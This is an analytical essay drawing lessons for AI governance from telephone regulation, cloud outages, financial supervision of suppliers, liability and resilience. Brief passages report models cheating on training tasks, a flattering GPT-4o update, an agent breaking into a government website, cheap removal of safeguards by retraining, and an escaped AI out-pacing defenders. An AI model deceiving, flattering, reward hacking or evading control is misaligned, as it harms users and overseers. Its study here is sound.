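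Common ownership also helped after a disaster. In February 1975, a fire in a Manhattan exchange cut off about 170,000 telephones. Bell sent in thousands of workers, diverted equipment that its factories had made for other exchanges, and restored service in about three weeks.

Regulators rewarded investment in reliability by letting Bell charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. If the allowed return was 10 percent and Bell could raise money at 8 percent, a $100 million backup system earned its owners an extra $2 million a year, whether or not callers would have chosen to pay for it. Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that a regulated company has a reason to invest too much when its allowed return is higher than its cost of raising money. Bell's customers paid for the extra equipment in their bills, and most could not switch to another company.

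Bell also cited the safety of the network to keep competitors out, arguing that other companies' equipment could harm it. It even opposed the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC sided with Bell, but a federal court overturned its decision in 1956. The FCC did not strike down Bell's general ban on outside equipment until 1968.

Like Bell, a single AI project could apply one safety standard everywhere, and a government could pay for its safety work as regulators paid for Bell's backup systems. But callers notice immediately when a telephone is dead, so anyone could check what Bell's spending achieved. A guaranteed return on AI safety spending would produce more spending, and the regulator might be unable to tell whether the models had become safer. The Hush-A-Phone dispute and the steel companies' vote against plastic pipes also suggest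 that the standards authority Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could be used to keep out competitors' products.

### The break-up and the failures of 1991

On January 1, 1984, under a court-approved plan, AT&T kept its long-distance business and gave up its local telephone networks to seven regional companies. By the early 1990s, 15 holding companies controlled over 93 percent of local lines and three companies had nearly 89 percent of the long-distance market, according to *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The FCC could now compare large local companies with each other, as yardstick competition requires, but the regional companies no longer had a common parent to pass warnings between them.

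Failures disrupted telephone service in Los Angeles on June 10, 1991, in the Washington and Baltimore area on June 26, and in Pittsburgh on July 1 and again on July 2. The Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms’ Failure to Share Information* reported that FCC investigators had traced the failures mainly to a software fault in switches from one supplier, DSC Communications of Texas. Key operations staff at Bell Atlantic, which served Washington, apparently did not know about Pacific Bell's failure in Los Angeles 16 days earlier. The investigators concluded that the companies could have avoided or at least limited the later failures by sharing what they knew.

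The break-up was one cause, and new technology was another. Major local companies used computers to switch calls in 26 percent of their switching offices in 1980, and GAO expected the figure to reach 94 percent by 1994. Fibre-optic cables carried far more calls than copper ones, so a single cut could affect many more people. An undivided Bell System would have faced the same technical risks, but engineers in Washington would probably have heard about what happened in Los Angeles sooner. The investigators found almost no evidence that the American telephone system as a whole had become less reliable.

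AT&T's own standards failed that September, when a breakdown cut off most long-distance calls to and from New York for more than seven hours. Air traffic controllers depended on the same lines, so 1,174 flights were delayed or cancelled. The FCC's chairman was among the stranded passengers (Los Angeles Times, *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*). AT&T told the FCC that the failure became a problem because staff had not followed existing procedures (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*). The FCC criticised AT&T's management and ordered the company to study its operations (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems*, 1991).

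At the time, nobody knew how often such failures happened. Congress asked GAO to find out, and GAO sent a questionnaire to the 18 largest companies. They reported 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991 that lasted at least 15 minutes and affected at least 10,000 customers. In total, these outages affected 69.3 million customers, counting each customer once per outage.

Only ten outages affected 500,000 or more customers each, but together they accounted for 54 percent of all customers affected. Software problems caused a fifth of the outages but accounted for more than half of the customers affected, partly because one failure in 1990 affected 21.7 million.

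### Which failures to report

In February 1992, the FCC adopted a rule requiring telephone companies to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and affected at least 50,000 customers. Companies had 90 minutes to notify the FCC and 30 days to send a full written report. A council of industry leaders soon recommended lowering the threshold to 30,000 customers. Companies first tried this voluntarily, and the FCC later made it compulsory. The table uses GAO's survey to show what each threshold would have covered in 1990 and 1991.

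| Outages counted | Number | Customers affected | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the survey | 1,006 | 69.3 million | 100% |
| At least 30,000 customers and 30 minutes | 282 | 53.7 million | 77% |
| At least 50,000 customers and 30 minutes | 121 | 47.6 million | 69% |

The lower limit more than doubled the number of reports but covered only another 9 percent of affected customers. It was still useful, because a small outage can reveal a fault that would later cause a large one. Under the original limit, companies would not have had to report a first failure that affected 40,000 people, even if the same software ran in every big city.

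Companies also had to identify the root cause of each outage and discuss whether any recommended practice could have prevented it. An industry group, the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), thought the most useful part of the system was that carriers could see each other's reports almost immediately. Engineers used the reports to draw up more than 700 recommended practices, such as keeping backup power and signalling links physically separate from the main ones. The FCC encouraged but did not require companies to follow these practices.

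The rule's wording left gaps. The FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004) noted that some carriers counted a business with tens of thousands of lines as one customer. An outage that affected 29,999 customers could also last for decades without anyone having to report it. The FCC therefore changed the measure in 2004 to user-minutes, the number of users potentially affected multiplied by the length of the outage. Under the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), companies must report an outage of at least 30 minutes if it reaches 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 users reaches that threshold after 30 minutes, and one that affects 10,000 users reaches it after 90.

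The 2004 rules also extended compulsory reporting to mobile and satellite companies. The FCC had first tried a voluntary system for companies outside the original rule. In one phase of the trial, it asked 28 companies to report every month, even if they had no outages. On average, 17.5 companies took part each month, and important fields were blank in most reports. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team had already found in 1995 that mobile companies generally kept outage information within their own corporate group.

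Until 2004, anyone could read the reports. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, officials and companies worried that terrorists could use the reports to find weak points in the network, and the FCC made them confidential in its final order of August 2004. FCC staff can still share general lessons with the engineers who write recommended practices, but a carrier can no longer look up what went wrong at a competitor.

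Today's rules also cover internet calling. A company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of determining that an outage is reportable, and usually sends a fuller report within three days and a final one within 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*. The FCC now shares the reports with federal, state and Tribal agencies. During disasters, providers file daily status reports instead of the ordinary ones. In May 2026, the FCC (2026) limited that duty to providers with their own network facilities.

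### What the outage data changed

The FCC credited compulsory reporting with making telephone networks more reliable. Companies filed 219 initial outage reports in 1996 and 142 in 2002, a fall of 35 percent. The Department of Homeland Security told the FCC that the practices based on these reports had led to "vast improvements in system reliability".

The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look. Companies filed 230 reports in 1999, 142 in 2000, 200 in 2001 and 142 in 2002. Swings that large are unlikely to be chance, so something other than steadily improving safety practices must have affected the numbers. The FCC also had no comparable group of telephone companies exempt from reporting. Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of failure in the public switched telephone network*, attributed much of the network's dependability to human intervention and to switches that could test and repair themselves.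 Those switches might have improved without the reporting rule.

Several features of the system would suit AI developers, such as a short initial warning (already part of the EU's voluntary code), identification of the root cause, and a single measure of severity. The failed trial also suggests that voluntary reporting misses many incidents even among only 28 companies.

Other features of telephone regulation depend on outages being easy to notice and repair. A telephone company can't hide an outage from 30,000 callers, but OpenAI apparently did not know for weeks that its agent had broken into an Australian government website. A telephone company can also restore service by repairing a switch, whereas a developer can't recover every copy of a stolen model.

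Outages are also frequent enough for regulators to tell whether a rule is working. If companies normally have 200 a year and a new rule cuts that to 140, regulators can distinguish the drop from chance with about five months of data from each of the periods before and after the rule. If AI developers have four serious incidents a year and a rule achieves the same 30 percent cut, regulators need about 19 years of data from each period. Both figures assume that incidents are independent and use the usual test of two standard errors. The technology would have changed completely by then, so AI regulators would have to learn mostly from near misses and the details of each case.

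User-minutes have no obvious equivalent for AI either. A model giving one terrorist useful advice about a biological weapon would count as only a few user-minutes. An AI reporting rule needs a measure of how much harm an incident could have caused, and people will disagree about that far more than about the length of an outage.

### Thousands of providers and unlawful calls

Internet calling made it possible to start a telephone company with rented servers and some software. It also made automated calls, or robocalls, very cheap and let callers display a false number, so a scammer could call a million people and appear to be calling from their bank. The FCC could not station inspectors at thousands of small companies, so it came to rely on three measures that make the companies check each other.

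The first measure is call authentication, a system known as STIR/SHAKEN. It works in three steps.

1. The caller's telephone company attaches a digital signature to the call. The signature has one of three grades. The highest means that the company knows its customer and knows that the customer may use the number. The middle grade means that it knows only the customer. The lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
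2. Other companies pass the signature along with the call.
3. The receiving company checks the signature. It can then label the call as suspicious or block it, or use the signature to find out who let the call in.

A valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a scammer who rents a real number can get the highest grade. Older equipment that doesn't use internet technology also drops the signature, so the receiving company may have nothing to check.

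The second measure deals with the many unlawful calls that start in other countries, where the FCC has little power over the caller's telephone company. Every such call has to enter the American network through an American company, known as a gateway provider. Gateway providers must sign unsigned calls that display American numbers, respond within 24 hours to requests to trace a call, and block traffic that the FCC has identified as unlawful. A cloud company that rents chips to a foreign AI developer is a similar chokepoint.

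The third measure is a register, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every voice provider must join it and certify what it does to stop unlawful calls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bars More Than 1,200 Providers for Robocall Rule Violations* (2025). Providers may accept calls only from companies on the register, so a company removed from it is "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network", according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

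### The removals of 2025

On August 6, 2025, the FCC removed 185 providers from the register. The FCC (2025) said they had kept deficient certifications after repeated warnings and had apparently taken part in illegal calling campaigns or failed to help investigators. On August 25 it removed another 1,203 (Roth Jackson, 2025). All other providers had two business days to stop accepting calls from the removed providers.

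The FCC removed almost 1,400 certifications in two rounds over three weeks. Broadband Breakfast called removal the "death penalty" for a telephone company. TransNexus calculated in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* that the two rounds covered about 13.7 percent of the certifications on file, so the register must have held about 10,000 before August.

Unlike a regulator of a duopoly, the FCC could do this without stranding customers, who had thousands of other companies to choose from. The roughly 8,700 remaining providers carried out the order because they could be punished if they kept accepting the calls, so the FCC did not have to seize equipment or visit offices.

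The number of removals doesn't show how many unlawful calls stopped. The FCC removed the second group for failing to keep accurate certifications, and a dormant company with an old address counts as one removal, the same as a company that carries 100 million fraudulent calls. Robocalls overall show no clear drop since 2021, when large carriers had to start signing calls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls that year and slightly more in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so fraudulent calls could still have fallen.

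The first 185 companies removed were barred only until they complied with the rules, but a removed company needs the FCC's approval to file again. An owner who expects a refusal might instead register a new company under another name. If a new company costs $5,000 to set up and earns $1,000 a day from fraudulent calls, removing it after 30 days still leaves its owner with $25,000. The FCC would have to remove it within five days to prevent a profit, but the August removals followed repeated warnings. Checking who owns each new company would probably prevent more fraud than removing old ones faster.

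A similar register could help oversee companies that host and adapt open-weight models, because there may be thousands of them and most are small. Cloud companies could agree, or be required, to serve only registered hosts. The same weakness would apply, since a host removed from the register can start another company and download the published model again. A frontier developer that lost its computing power and staff couldn't return as easily.

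The larger difference is that a telephone company needs other companies to accept its calls, while an AI developer that owns its chips can operate without its rivals' cooperation. A person with suitable hardware can also run an open-weight model without connecting to anyone. Speed matters too. Some delay in cutting off a company removed from a register is tolerable when the harm comes from many small frauds, but two business days would be too long if the company were helping someone attack a power grid.

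### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Cloud computing has the opposite market structure, with a few suppliers and very many customers. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a fault began in the Northern Virginia data centres of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the fault to the system that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, a widely used database.

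One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the database's addresses. Amazon ran three copies of a second program to put the plans into effect, so that the others could carry on if one failed. That night, one copy checked that its plan was up to date and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, another copy put a newer plan into effect. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and the other copy deleted the old plan as out of date, which left no addresses. The system could not repair itself.

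Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but by then the fault had spread. The system that manages the servers Amazon rents out depended on the database and had lost its connection to many of them. When the database returned, so many servers tried to reconnect at once that the system stalled, and Amazon had no established procedure for this. Health checks later took working equipment out of service because its network settings had not yet arrived. The main disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

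Downdetector, a website that collects complaints, received more than 11 million reports about over 2,500 companies during Amazon's cloud outage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Amazon Cloud Outage Takes Down Many Online Services Around the World*. The companies included Snapchat, the online broker Robinhood and McDonald's, whose app was affected. MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* reported that in Britain the outage affected Lloyds, Halifax, the tax authority and the London Stock Exchange Group's data feed. Complaints are a rough measure, since a user whose app stops working may blame the wrong company. Nation.Cymru listed a rise in reports about BT, Vodafone and Sky, but some of their customers may only have been unable to reach other websites.

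A regulator counting organisations would have seen a broker, a tax office and a restaurant chain as separate, with no obvious connection. Being in different regions did not fully protect customers either. For more than an hour, customers of one Amazon data service could not log in with certain credentials in any region of the world, because the service checked those credentials in Virginia. Customers also could not open support requests for almost three hours, because the support system had moved to another region as planned but then blocked legitimate users.

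AI customers could fail together in the same way. A hospital, a bank and a law firm might buy from three software companies that all use the same model. A flaw in that model would affect all three, and a backup product from a fourth company wouldn't help if it used the same model too. If a developer has one copy of a model check another copy's work, both may make the same mistake, a risk that Amazon's three identical programs also illustrate.

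The cloud outage was easier to detect than many AI failures would be. Amazon's customers saw error messages within minutes, but if a model started giving slightly worse medical advice, its customers would get no error message and might not notice for months.

### Financial regulators and their suppliers

The EU and Britain have responded to this dependence by supervising the suppliers directly, though only for the services they sell to financial firms. Both wrote their laws before the Amazon outage. In November 2025, three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities jointly named the EU's first 19 critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the procedure.

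First, the authorities collected the registers in which banks and other financial companies list their technology contracts. They then judged how important each supplier was. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the four criteria that the Digital Operational Resilience Act sets for this: the damage that a large failure would do, the importance of the financial companies that depend on the supplier, how far they use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. Finally, the authorities notified each supplier and considered its reply before deciding.

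The list covers cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of financial technology. It includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. It also includes the London Stock Exchange Group, whose data feed had failed during the Amazon outage a month earlier. The list therefore has fewer independent suppliers than names.

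Britain began by designating four companies as critical third parties: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, oversight began on July 13, 2026, and designation is not an authorisation to do business. Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers. The Treasury can add other companies, and according to its press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the law sets no maximum number.

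| | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three EU financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| Suppliers so far | 19 | 4 |
| Who supervises them | One lead authority for each supplier | The Bank of England and two financial regulators, jointly |
| What supervisors can demand | Records, explanations and access for inspectors | Information, resilience tests, self-assessments and reports of major incidents |
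| Last resort | National regulators can tell financial companies to stop using a supplier | Regulators can restrict what a supplier sells to financial companies |

The EU authorities can only recommend changes to a supplier's systems, but they can fine a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection. The fine is up to 1 percent of average daily worldwide revenue for each day of refusal, for at most six months. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million over six months. British regulators can also make binding rules for designated suppliers.

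With so few suppliers, each supervisor can get to know them well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists. In January 2026, British and EU regulators agreed to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). If the regulators also share what they learn, one inspection could serve both, and a supplier would find it harder to give them different accounts.

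### Why the last resort is hard to use

The strongest threat in both regimes is to separate a supplier from its financial customers, which would hurt the customers too. Suppose a bank loses an average of $5 million a year to its cloud supplier's outages and would lose $2 million with a competitor. If moving all its systems costs $30 million, the bank would need ten years to recover the cost, so it stays. An order that made 200 such banks leave would cost them $6 billion. It could also cause new failures, because each bank would have to move its payment and account systems in a hurry.

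The supplier can make the same calculation and will conclude that the regulator is unlikely to give the order. As with Boeing, a smaller penalty, such as a ban on taking new financial customers, is a more believable threat.

Regulators can also make switching easier. In 1996, Congress gave American telephone customers the right to keep their number when they change companies. A business whose provider lost its place on the robocall register could therefore move without changing its number. The EU's Data Act similarly requires cloud companies to help customers leave, and is due to ban most switching charges from January 2027. But the Act can't remove the cost of rewriting software that a bank has built around one supplier's tools.

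Switching between AI models may be easier than switching between clouds, because a competitor's model accepts mostly the same requests. But switching will become harder once AI agents have spent years learning a customer's systems. A threat to suspend an AI developer is therefore probably more believable now than it will be later.

Financial regulators could extend this kind of oversight to an AI developer if enough banks came to depend on it. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the British designations followed a parliamentary committee's report on AI in financial services. However, British supervisors can examine only the resilience of the services a supplier sells to financial firms. They could check whether a model would remain available to a bank during a cyberattack, but would have no power to investigate whether the model could help someone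 carry out an attack.

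## Cheaper safety methods, liability and resilience

A regulator can station inspectors at three developers but not at fifty, and it can more easily shut one down when customers have many others to choose from. Other safety measures may depend less on the number of developers. Three questions help to identify them:

- Does the measure reduce risk even if only some developers adopt it?
- Does it keep working when a new developer enters the market?
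- Does it work when no developer has enough of a lead to slow down?

### What a safety method costs

A developer under competitive pressure will keep a safety method only if it takes little computing power and time. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that gives up one percentage point of its computing power for capability research finishes the takeoff period about three days later. A method that adds a month of testing causes nine times as much delay. Some developers accept delays anyway. By late November 2026, Anthropic had postponed training its next model, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* But a developer level with its rivals may feel unable to wait.

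Safety training can also make a model less capable, which researchers call the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two safety training datasets, in which greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is simple to add and reduces the model's ability only slightly.

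The costs of some safety methods have fallen quickly. Anthropic's earlier filter against jailbreaks added 23 percent to the computing needed to run a model and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) refuses 0.05 percent. It first runs a simple check on numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. It uses a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version, which used about 50 percent more than the old filter. This suggests that the new system adds around 1 percent to the computing needed to run a model. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, the cost of filtering would fall from $2.3 billion to less than $100 million.

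Other methods need almost no extra computing. Models sometimes learn to cheat on their training tasks, and this can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that when training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, misalignment stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Training a model on documents that taught it the same idea did not have this effect.

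AI agents can now search for such methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, tested each one by training the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and compared scores on a shared leaderboard. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

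The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. At $4 an hour per agent, a full run costs at most $960 plus the cost of the chips. Human experts, who earned $150 an hour, proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best of these ideas after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the experts could not test and revise their ideas. The code is public, so a developer without a safety team could use it.

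The agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training, and they warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Studying those failures takes long experiments, so alignment could fall behind capability, and developers would again need time to spare.

Some developers may not use a safety method even when it is cheap and published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models. Developers of six models mentioned selecting training data for safety, one reported testing what happens when someone alters the model, and none mentioned training the model to resist alteration. Developers may use methods they don't mention, but other evidence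 also suggests uneven effort. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave six of nine companies an F for their preparation for existential risks, and none did better than a D+.

A cheap safety method reduces the risk from each developer that uses it, whatever the others do. For weakest-link risks, the least careful developer must use it too, which may require a law. Such a law would be easier to pass and enforce if the method added 1 percent to costs instead of 23 percent.

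### Publishing capability findings

A developer that publishes a safety method helps its rivals become safer. In Gan's model, described earlier, developers slow down if they all publish every capability finding immediately, even though publishing a better way to train powerful models seems more dangerous because it helps rivals go faster.

Suppose three developers share everything they learn. One does enough extra research to bring its own arrival forward by a month if it were working alone. Because its work is only a third of the shared effort, all three arrive a third of a month earlier. The developer receives its reward slightly sooner, which is worth *r*/3, but it gets no better chance of winning the prize. The extra danger is *V*/3. It therefore prefers the slower pace if

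*V*/3 ≥ *r*/3, or *V* ≥ *r*.

This is the same hurdle as under a common rule. With *N* developers, the danger and the benefit of speed are both divided by *N*, so the number of developers cancels out. If research is private, only the danger is divided, because each developer keeps the whole benefit of its own speed. In Gan's main scenario, removing only the contest for the prize would leave capability research at 0.33 percent of computing power, compared with 0.06 percent under complete sharing.

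In practice, publication falls short of complete sharing. A developer that publishes six months late keeps a six-month head start, which raises its chance of winning against two otherwise equal rivals from 33 to 44 percent in the same scenario. Even a one-month delay raises it to 35 percent. New companies and foreign rivals could also read the findings without publishing their own. Complete sharing therefore requires every developer to take part and someone to check for secret research, as an agreement to slow down would.

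### Publishing the models themselves

Publishing a model's weights, unlike publishing findings, gives others a finished model that they don't have to train. Outside researchers can study its internal workings, and a hospital or a security team can run it without sending private data to anyone. Open models also limit the power of a few companies. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral called open, independently examined models "the check on that concentration of power".

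But a developer can't recall published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because users have their own copies.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards is also cheap. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences outside testers have checked withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

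Removing dangerous material before training seems to give longer-lasting protection, because retraining can't easily add the missing knowledge. One filtering method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, which would be under $1.4 million for the $140 million training run described earlier. However, it also removed many harmless documents, and the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user gave it a textbook. Filtering may not suit hacking at all, since network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

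*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models does not address the real weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a serious flaw, but the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples, close the account and withdraw the altered model.

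Developers can also release a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, describes how the company first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights last. Anthropic still argued that the model created a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare only if no other developer has already published a similar model, so it becomes less reliable as more developers publish weights.

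### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would halve that risk. The precaution prevents $100 million of damage on average, so a developer that must pay for all the damage saves an average of $50 million by buying it. Without liability, the developer has no financial reason to buy it. This incentive is the same whether there are two developers or fifty, and a new company is liable from its first day.

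It fails when the damage is larger than the company, because a bankrupt developer can't pay the rest.

| Developer's assets | Most it can pay | Average saving from the precaution | Worth $50 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | $30 million | No |
| $500 million | $500 million | $5 million | No |

How well liability works depends partly on market structure. If many small developers replace a few large ones, more of them will have too little to lose for liability to deter them.

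Victims must also find out who harmed them. A fraudster might use an open-weight model that three companies altered in turn, and common changes such as retraining can erase the hidden marks that identify a model. If victims can identify the developer in only one case out of five, the developer expects to pay only a fifth of the damages. Courts have sometimes divided the damages among the companies that might be responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken couldn't tell which company had made it, so California's Supreme Court let her seek damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Under that rule, however, careful companies pay for the mistakes of careless ones.

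Even a victim who knows which developer built the agent may have to prove negligence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, or that a user who jailbroke the model broke the chain of causation. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove negligence, because the developer would pay whether or not it was careless.

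Insurance could help small developers pay for harm they cause, and insurers could charge careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but not necessarily catastrophes. Insurers now seem to be preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

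Having more developers to insure helps an insurer only if their failures are independent. If they are, an insurer with 50 clients, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of a $1 billion loss, would owe more than $3 billion in only about 2 percent of years. If a shared flaw made all 50 clients fail together, the insurer would owe $50 billion in 2 percent of years.

Ordinary liability cannot deter developers from risking a catastrophe that no court would survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of the catastrophe may not deter them either. Suppose two players can each deploy an AI that costs $10 billion, has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and earns $100 billion if it is. If it is unsafe, each player loses $500 billion, no matter who deployed it. A player who goes first loses $210 billion on average, while one who lets the other go first loses $250 billion.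 Going first is better by $40 billion, and this would be true even if the catastrophe were ten times as costly, because both players bear that loss in either case.

The paper therefore proposes that developers pay a deposit before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In this example, a deposit of more than $40 billion would remove the advantage of going first without a certificate. The paper calculates that the penalty would have to be twice what a catastrophe costs each developer, or $1 trillion here, to make both as careful as society would want in every case. No company could afford that, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some dangerous deployments. It could also keep out small developers that can't raise the money.

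### Sharing the prize

The windfall clause described earlier changes the reward instead. Developers have to pledge a larger share of their profits as their number grows. In the model that Bova and colleagues used, with public capabilities, a µ of 2 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 42 percent for two developers that pledge nothing. To keep the risk at that level, five developers would have to pledge about 55 percent of the prize, and twenty about 88 percent. These figures assume that developers value the donations as much as their own profits. If they value them half as much, five developers would have to pledge about 71 percent.

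A developer may hope to benefit from other companies' pledges without making its own, so Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. They found that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But a new company could stop the clause from taking effect by refusing to sign, and a winner with enough power might ignore its promise.

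### Preparing society for attacks and accidents

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A software update that closes a security hole stops attacks through that hole, whichever model the attacker used. Developers could let defenders use their best models first to find such holes. A three-month head start may be enough for web browsers, which update themselves, but not for old hospital equipment or power-station controls that operators can't easily switch off.

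Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on AI models' safeguards, which vary greatly. In tests reported by *BioFirewall* (2026), three Claude models refused to deal with toxin sequences 0, 76 and 83 percent of the time. But a criminal can avoid the checks by finding one DNA company that doesn't do them, or by using a machine that makes DNA in a private laboratory. Governments would therefore have to require checks from every DNA company and from the makers of such machines.

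Hospitals, laboratories and emergency services can also prepare before anyone knows which danger will come, and no AI developer has to cooperate or slow down for them to do so. If cases of a disease double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days earlier means doctors start with an eighth as many cases. The same laboratories and medical supplies help against natural outbreaks, so spending on them is useful even if no AI disaster happens.

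Resilience is weakest against harm that people can't reverse or that spreads faster than they can respond. A new virus could infect millions before a vaccine was ready. An AI system that had escaped human control and was more capable than its opponents could find new weaknesses faster than they repaired old ones. If those opponents relied on copies of the same system, their defences might also fail. Software updates and DNA checks also wouldn't stop a government or company from using an obedient AI to seize power.
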